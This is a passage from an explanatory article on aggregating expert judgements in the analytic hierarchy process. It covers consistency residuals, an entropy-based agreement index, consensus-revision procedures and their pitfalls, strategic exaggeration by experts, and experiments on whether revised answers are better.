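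The residuals give more information. To get them, the analyst divides each of the expert's answers by the corresponding ratio of her fitted weights. A result above 1 means the answer is high compared with her others, and one below 1 means it is low. BPMSG's *AHP Online Calculator* (2013) does something similar, highlighting the three most inconsistent answers and recommending a value for each. Siraj, in *Inconsistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process*, proposes controlling inconsistency while the expert is still filling in the matrix, because a matrix can contain strong local contradictions even when its overall consistency looks fine.

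Residuals can single out an answer only when there are at least four items. With three items and answers of 2, 2 and 8, each answer misses its fitted ratio by the same factor of 1.26, so any of them could be the mistake. In the four-item matrix from Lundy and colleagues, five of the six answers fit the weights 6:2:3:1 exactly. The sixth misses its fitted ratio by a factor of 1.34, and no other answer misses by more than 1.16.

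None of this helps when experts are consistent but disagree. Kadenko compares such a panel to an orchestra in which each instrument is perfectly tuned, but to a different pitch. If two experts have weights of 4:2:1 and 1:2:4, their CRs and the group's CR are all zero, and so is every residual between an expert's answers and that expert's own weights. To find the disagreement, the analyst has to compare each expert's answers with the group's weights.

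### The double-entropy index

In the procedure of Tsyganok and colleagues, the analyst first measures agreement on each item separately. The analyst derives weights from every spanning tree in every expert's matrix and rounds them, for example to the nearest 0.01. This gives each item a list of estimated weights, one per tree, which the analyst scores with an index that Andriy Olenko and Tsyganok published in 2016.

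The index uses entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how evenly a total divides into shares p. It is zero when one share takes everything and highest when all shares are equal. Suppose the estimates take k different values on a scale of N grades. The index combines two entropies:

- H(P) describes how far apart the values are. Its shares are the k − 1 gaps between neighbouring values, plus a remainder that brings the total to N − 1 + (N − 1)/(k − 1), with the fraction rounded down.
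- H(Q) describes how the estimates divide among the values. Its shares are the proportions of estimates at each value.

The analyst rescales both to run from 0 to 1, giving H*(P) and H*(Q), and calculates

agreement = 1 − (H*(P) + H*(Q))/2

For the experts with weights 4:2:1 and 1:2:4, each matrix has three trees, which all give that expert's weights. Item 1 therefore has three estimates of 0.57 and three of 0.14. Rounding to 0.01 makes a scale of 100 grades, on which the two values are 43 grades apart. The total for two values is 99 + 99 = 198, so the shares are 43/198 and 155/198, and H(P) is 0.523. With two values, H(P) can range from 0.032, when they are one grade apart, to 0.693, when they are at opposite ends of the scale. Rescaling this range to run from 0 to 1 gives H*(P) = 0.743.

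The estimates divide equally between the two values, so H(Q) = ln 2 = 0.693. The maximum for six estimates is ln 6 = 1.792, which gives H*(Q) = 0.387. The agreement on item 1 is then 1 − (0.743 + 0.387)/2 = 0.43. Item 3 has the same score. Item 2 scores 1 because both experts give it a weight of 0.29.

Tsyganok and colleagues require every item to score above 0.7. They say they based this figure on empirical considerations and that deriving a threshold analytically would need separate research. One difficulty is that the score depends on the number of trees, which grows with the number of items. If two consistent experts' weights for an item differ by 0.15, the item scores about 0.63 when they compare three items and 0.75 when they compare seven. The disagreement is the same, but the highest possible H(Q) rises with the number of estimates, so an even split between two values lowers the score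 less.

*Determining adequate consistency levels for aggregation of expert estimates* (2024) examines how consistent the estimates must be before the analyst merges them. The required level should depend on how much error is acceptable, because a panel choosing a supplier can tolerate more error than one setting a safety limit. But no threshold for agreement can protect against an error that all the experts share.

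### The revision rule

If an item scores 0.7 or less, the analyst calculates the group's weights and the ratios between them. She searches that item's row in every expert's matrix for the answer with the largest absolute difference from the corresponding group ratio. She asks the expert who gave it to move it towards that ratio, recalculates the group's weights and the scores, and repeats these steps until every item passes. In Tsyganok and colleagues' published worked example, every item passes at the start, so the analyst requests no revisions.

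The experts with weights 4:2:1 and 1:2:4 provide a test. Their group weights are equal, so every group ratio is 1. In row 1, the first expert's answers are 2 and 4, and the second's are 1/2 and 1/4. The answer furthest from 1 is the first expert's a13 = 4, so the analyst asks her to lower it. Suppose she agrees to change it to 1.

After this one concession, her answers are 2, 2 and 1. The first two still imply that item 1 is four times as important as item 3, but she now calls them equal, so her CR rises from 0 to 0.19 and she fails Saaty's test. The group's answers become 1, 1 and 1/2, with a CR of about 0.05. Without tree ratings, the group's weights move from one third each to 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41, which puts item 3, the other expert's favourite, first.

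The agreement scores fall too. The first expert's three trees used to give identical weights, but now they give 4:2:1, 2:1:2 and 1:2:1. The scores for items 1 and 3 both drop from 0.43 to 0.31. The score for item 2, on which the experts agreed completely, drops from 1 to 0.49, so all three items now fail. If the analyst looks at row 1 again, the next request also goes to the first expert, this time to lower a12 from 2 to about 0.8.

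Smaller steps would reduce the damage without preventing it. Kadenko's version of the rule moves an answer halfway to the group's ratio. Here it changes 4 to 2.5, which gives the first expert a CR of 0.02 but still lowers item 1's score, to 0.35. Kadenko shows the procedure working for three experts and four items, where all three matrices eventually become the same consistent matrix, with weights 8:4:2:1. But those experts ranked the items in the same order from the start and disagreed only slightly about the ratios. Kadenko requires each expert's answers to be free of cycles, but both experts in the test meet that condition.

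The rule also measures distance unevenly. An answer of 4 is 3 away from 1, but the opposite answer, 1/4, is only 0.75 away, so the rule favours asking whoever says "more" over whoever says "less". If the analyst had started with item 3, the rule would have sent the request to the second expert, whose a31 is 4. Comparing logarithms would fix this and show that the two experts are equally far from the group.

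### Moving the whole matrix

The contradiction arises because the expert changes one side of a triangle and leaves the other two alone. She can avoid it by moving all her answers by the same geometric fraction:

new a_ij = a_ij^α × g_ij^(1−α)

Here g_ij is the group's ratio and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of her own opinion that she keeps. If her original judgements were consistent, her revised matrix is a weighted geometric mean of two consistent matrices, so it is consistent too.

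With α = 1/2, the first expert's answers change from 2, 2 and 4 to √2, √2 and 2, and her CR stays at zero. The agreement scores now move in the right direction on the items in dispute:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | First expert's CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.43 | 1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| She changes a13 from 4 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| She moves every answer half-way | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0 |

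The group's weights still shift towards the second expert, to 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39, because only one expert has moved. If both move half-way, the weights stay equal, but the scores for items 1 and 3 reach only 0.57. Both experts have to move half-way three times before every item scores above 0.7. By then, the first expert judges item 1 to be 1.19 times as important as item 3, and the second judges it to be 0.84 times as important. Nearly all of their disagreement is gone, but the group's weights are the same as at the start.

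### Feedback with two-phase methods

The Kyiv researchers link this kind of feedback to single-phase aggregation. But for complete matrices and trees without ratings, AIJ gives the same group weights as the single-phase method, so the revision rule would lead to the same first request.

Y. C. Dong and colleagues had built feedback into AIJ before the Kyiv papers of 2016 and 2017. In 2010 they published two consensus models for the AHP that use the row geometric mean. Lin, Kou and colleagues (2020) describe these models in *Aggregation of the nearest consistency matrices with the acceptable consensus in AHP-GDM*. The main index is the average squared gap, in natural logarithms, between an expert's answers and the ratios of the AIJ weights. This equals her share of the pooled fit's misfit, divided by the number of comparisons. A second index measures how far her ranking of the items differs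 from the group's. Together, the two indices show which expert to approach, and the individual gaps show which comparison to ask her to revise and in which direction.

Dong and Saaty, in *An Analytic Hierarchy Process Model of Group Consensus*, chose AIJ over AIP because the experts would be revising their answers and AIJ avoids recalculating everybody's weights each time. Their loop has these steps:

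1. Every expert supplies a matrix with an acceptable CR, and a moderator, who can be a computer, merges them by geometric mean.
2. The moderator calculates Saaty's compatibility index between each expert's matrix and the group matrix.
3. The moderator approaches the expert with the highest index, leaving out anyone who has already refused, and suggests moving the whole matrix by the formula above.
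4. The expert accepts or refuses, and the moderator recalculates.

The loop ends when every expert's index is at or below a limit, when everyone has refused, or after a set number of rounds. Dong and Saaty suggest a limit of 1.01, far stricter than the usual 1.10. Each suggested matrix is a geometric mean of two acceptable matrices, so it is also acceptable by the theorem of Grošelj and Zadnik Stirn. An expert who accepts the suggestion always moves closer to the group. The one-comparison rule does not guarantee acceptable consistency, as the test above showed.

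An analyst can use a *consistency consensus matrix* to look for values the experts could share before asking anyone to change an answer. Moreno-Jiménez, Aguarón and Escobar (2007) presented it as support for negotiation in *The Core of Consistency in AHP-Group Decision Making*. For each comparison, the analyst calculates how far each expert's answer can move before that expert's matrix becomes too inconsistent, keeping the expert's other answers fixed. The overlap of these ranges is the set of values that every expert could adopt.

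With three items and a CR limit of 0.1, a consistent expert can change one answer by a factor of about 2.8 and stay within that limit. The expert with 4:2:1 could therefore lower a13 from 4 to about 1.4, and the one with 1:2:4 could raise it from 1/4 to about 0.7. These ranges do not overlap, so a13 stays empty. For a12 and a23, the ranges overlap between about 0.7 and 1.4. The earlier request failed because it asked the first expert to lower a13 to 1, well below the lowest value she could give.

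In *AHP-Group Decision Making Based on Consistency*, Aguarón, Escobar and colleagues (2019) use a later version that selects one precise value from each overlap. The analyst starts with the comparison on which the experts differ least and chooses the value that leaves the most room for the most inconsistent expert. She then enters this value in everyone's matrix and moves to the next comparison. In the example with 4:2:1 and 1:2:4, she would set a12 to 1 and then find no overlap for either of the other two comparisons. The method therefore works best when disagreement is moderate, and a panel with opposite views needs another way to complete the matrix.

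Aguarón and colleagues tested it on three decision makers, with influences in the proportions 5:4:2, who compared five options. They also tried adjusting the matrix towards the AIJ weights, within the permitted ranges. Lower figures are better in both columns:

| | Inconsistency of the group matrix (GCI) | Distance from the experts' answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIJ | 0.122 | 0.464 |
| Dong's procedure | 0.069 | 0.472 |
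| Consistency consensus matrix | 0.023 | 0.529 |
| The same, after its best adjustment for distance | 0.025 | 0.477 |

All four rank the options in the same order. AIJ necessarily has the smallest distance in the last column, because geometric AIJ with the row geometric mean minimises this distance. The analyst can also reduce its higher GCI to zero, without changing the distance of 0.464, by replacing the AIJ group matrix with the ratios of its own weights. The better argument for the consensus matrix is that each expert could adopt any one of its entries and still pass the consistency test.

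### Replacing answers without asking

Lin and colleagues revise the answers automatically. They first look for experts whose average squared gap exceeds 0.5, a limit they adopt because the literature has not established one. They then find the disputed comparisons by dividing the panel's highest answer by its lowest for each comparison. They replace the outlying expert's answers on those comparisons with the geometric mean of the other experts' answers. Finally, they replace each matrix with the nearest consistent one, measured in logarithms, whose entries are the ratios of the original's row geometric means.

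Once every matrix is consistent, the analyst no longer has to choose between AIJ and geometric AIP. But this last step changes nothing for anyone already using the row geometric mean, because a matrix and its nearest consistent matrix have the same row geometric means. Lin and colleagues also state that their method preserves unanimous preferences, which is true when preferences are measured by the row geometric mean but not when they are measured by the eigenvector. In Pérez and Mokotoff's example, the eigenvector method ranks item 1 ahead of item 2 for both experts, while the nearest consistent matrices tie them.

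The change therefore comes mainly from the replaced answers. In an example that Lin and colleagues take from Dong's 2010 paper, four of five people put option 1 far ahead of the three other options. The fifth puts option 3 first and has an average squared gap of 1.33. The procedure replaces four of his six answers, which changes his comparison of options 1 and 2 from 1/2 to 3.94 and raises the weight he gives option 1 from 0.23 to 0.60. The group's weight for option 1 rises from 0.53 to 0.61.

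Lin and colleagues call the result more reliable because it fits the panel's judgements better, but they wrote four of those judgements themselves. The new weights fit the five people's original answers less well than ordinary geometric AIJ does, with an average squared gap of 0.48 compared with 0.41. Nobody asked the fifth person whether he had misread the questions or knew something the others did not. The new weights are probably an improvement if he had misread them, but if he knew something, the procedure has deleted it.

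### Refusing, conforming and exaggerating

Dong and Saaty object to making people update their judgements, partly because people who feel uncomfortable in a group tend to give poor information. In their loop, experts can always refuse to revise, and they see only the group's merged answers, so nobody knows who disagrees with whom. Dong and Saaty intend the loop for exploratory judgements, which rest on untested assumptions. They expect judgements founded on theory and experience to change less readily, which limits the loop's use for panels chosen for their experience.

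The right to refuse a revision favours experts who use it over those who don't. Suppose the expert whose weights are 4:2:1 refuses only the first request, while the expert whose weights are 1:2:4 accepts every request to move half-way towards the group. After seven rounds both meet the limit of 1.01, and the group's weights have moved from one third each to 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, close to the first expert's own weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. An analyst using such a loop should therefore publish the first-round weights alongside the final ones, and report how many requests each expert accepted.

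An expert who expects to have to compromise can also gain by exaggerating in advance, and still look cooperative. Suppose the first expert believes 4:2:1 but states 9:3:1, then agrees to move half-way. She arrives at 3.7:1.9:1, close to what she believes. The group's weights are then almost equal, as they would be with honest answers and no revision. If she had answered honestly and made the same concession, item 1's weight would have fallen to 0.28.

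*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* reports a result by Sasaki that giving truthful comparisons is a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do, in only a few situations. It also gives an example of manipulation by the organiser. Six experts all rank option 1 first, and the group's weights are 0.37 for option 1 and 0.31 for option 2. The organiser then adds two experts who lobby for option 2, and option 2 wins by 0.33 to 0.27.

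The paper proposes reducing the influence of experts whose judgements are far from the group's, or who are less consistent than the panel's average. The first remedy has the same drawback as rating the spanning trees, since it treats an honest dissenter like a liar. The second assumes that invented answers will contradict one another, although the paper quotes Forman's remark that it is possible to be "perfectly consistent but consistently wrong". The assumption is plausible when the questions come in random order and time is short, but someone with a few minutes and a calculator can choose false weights and work out every ratio from them.

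### Whether revised answers are better

In 2009, Pedro Linares found in an experiment that automatically correcting people's matrices produced rankings that represented their preferences less well. He suggested repeating the experiment with corrections made by the participants themselves. Antoniades and Ishizaka did so with 31 people in *Experimental Evaluation of the Effectiveness of an Interactive Inconsistency Correction* (2014). The participants compared five ways of travelling from Portsmouth to Gatwick airport, which is a matter of preference, and the distances of five cities from Portsmouth, which have correct answers. Anyone whose CR was above 0.1 could revise the most inconsistent comparison, then the next, until their CR was no longer above 0.1 or they did not want to change anything else.

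Revision lowered CR for 22 people in the travel task and 18 in the distance task, but it did not clearly produce rankings they preferred. In the travel task, the 22 people chose among three rankings without knowing how each had been calculated. Nine chose the ranking from their revised answers, seven chose the automatic correction and six chose the original. In the distance task, 13 of the 18 preferred the revised ranking to the original, a result just short of statistical significance.

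The original ranking was closest to the real distances for 20 of the 31 people, the revised one for nine and the automatic one for two. Antoniades and Ishizaka conclude that revising is not worth the effort. However, 13 of the 31 made no corrections in this task, so their original and revised rankings were the same. If the count credits those ties to the original, the original and revised rankings were closest about equally often among the people who did revise. In that case, the comparison gives no evidence that revising improved accuracy and little evidence that it reduced it.

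In theory, lowering inconsistency can improve accuracy. Hurley and Finan (1997) simulated a decision maker whose answers were unbiased estimates of her real preferences, and found that artificially adjusting the matrix to lower its consistency ratio (CR) made the results more reliable. The benefit depends on the method of adjustment. Moving each answer partway towards the ratio of the expert's own row geometric means lowers the inconsistency but leaves those means unchanged, so the weights cannot become more accurate. If the answers are biased, as when the scale stops at 9 but the true ratio is 81, making them consistent can spread the bias to answers that were right.

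These studies concern one person's consistency, but a similar point applies to agreement on a panel. When all the experts have equal influence and move the same geometric fraction towards the group, the group's weights do not change, however close the experts become. Revision can improve the weights only if the experts who were further from the truth move more than the others. A formula that measures distance from the group cannot ensure this, because it contains no information about the truth, but a conversation might. If the analyst shows an expert which of her answers differs most from the group's and asks why, she may discover that she misread the question, or she may tell the panel something that changes the other members' answers instead.
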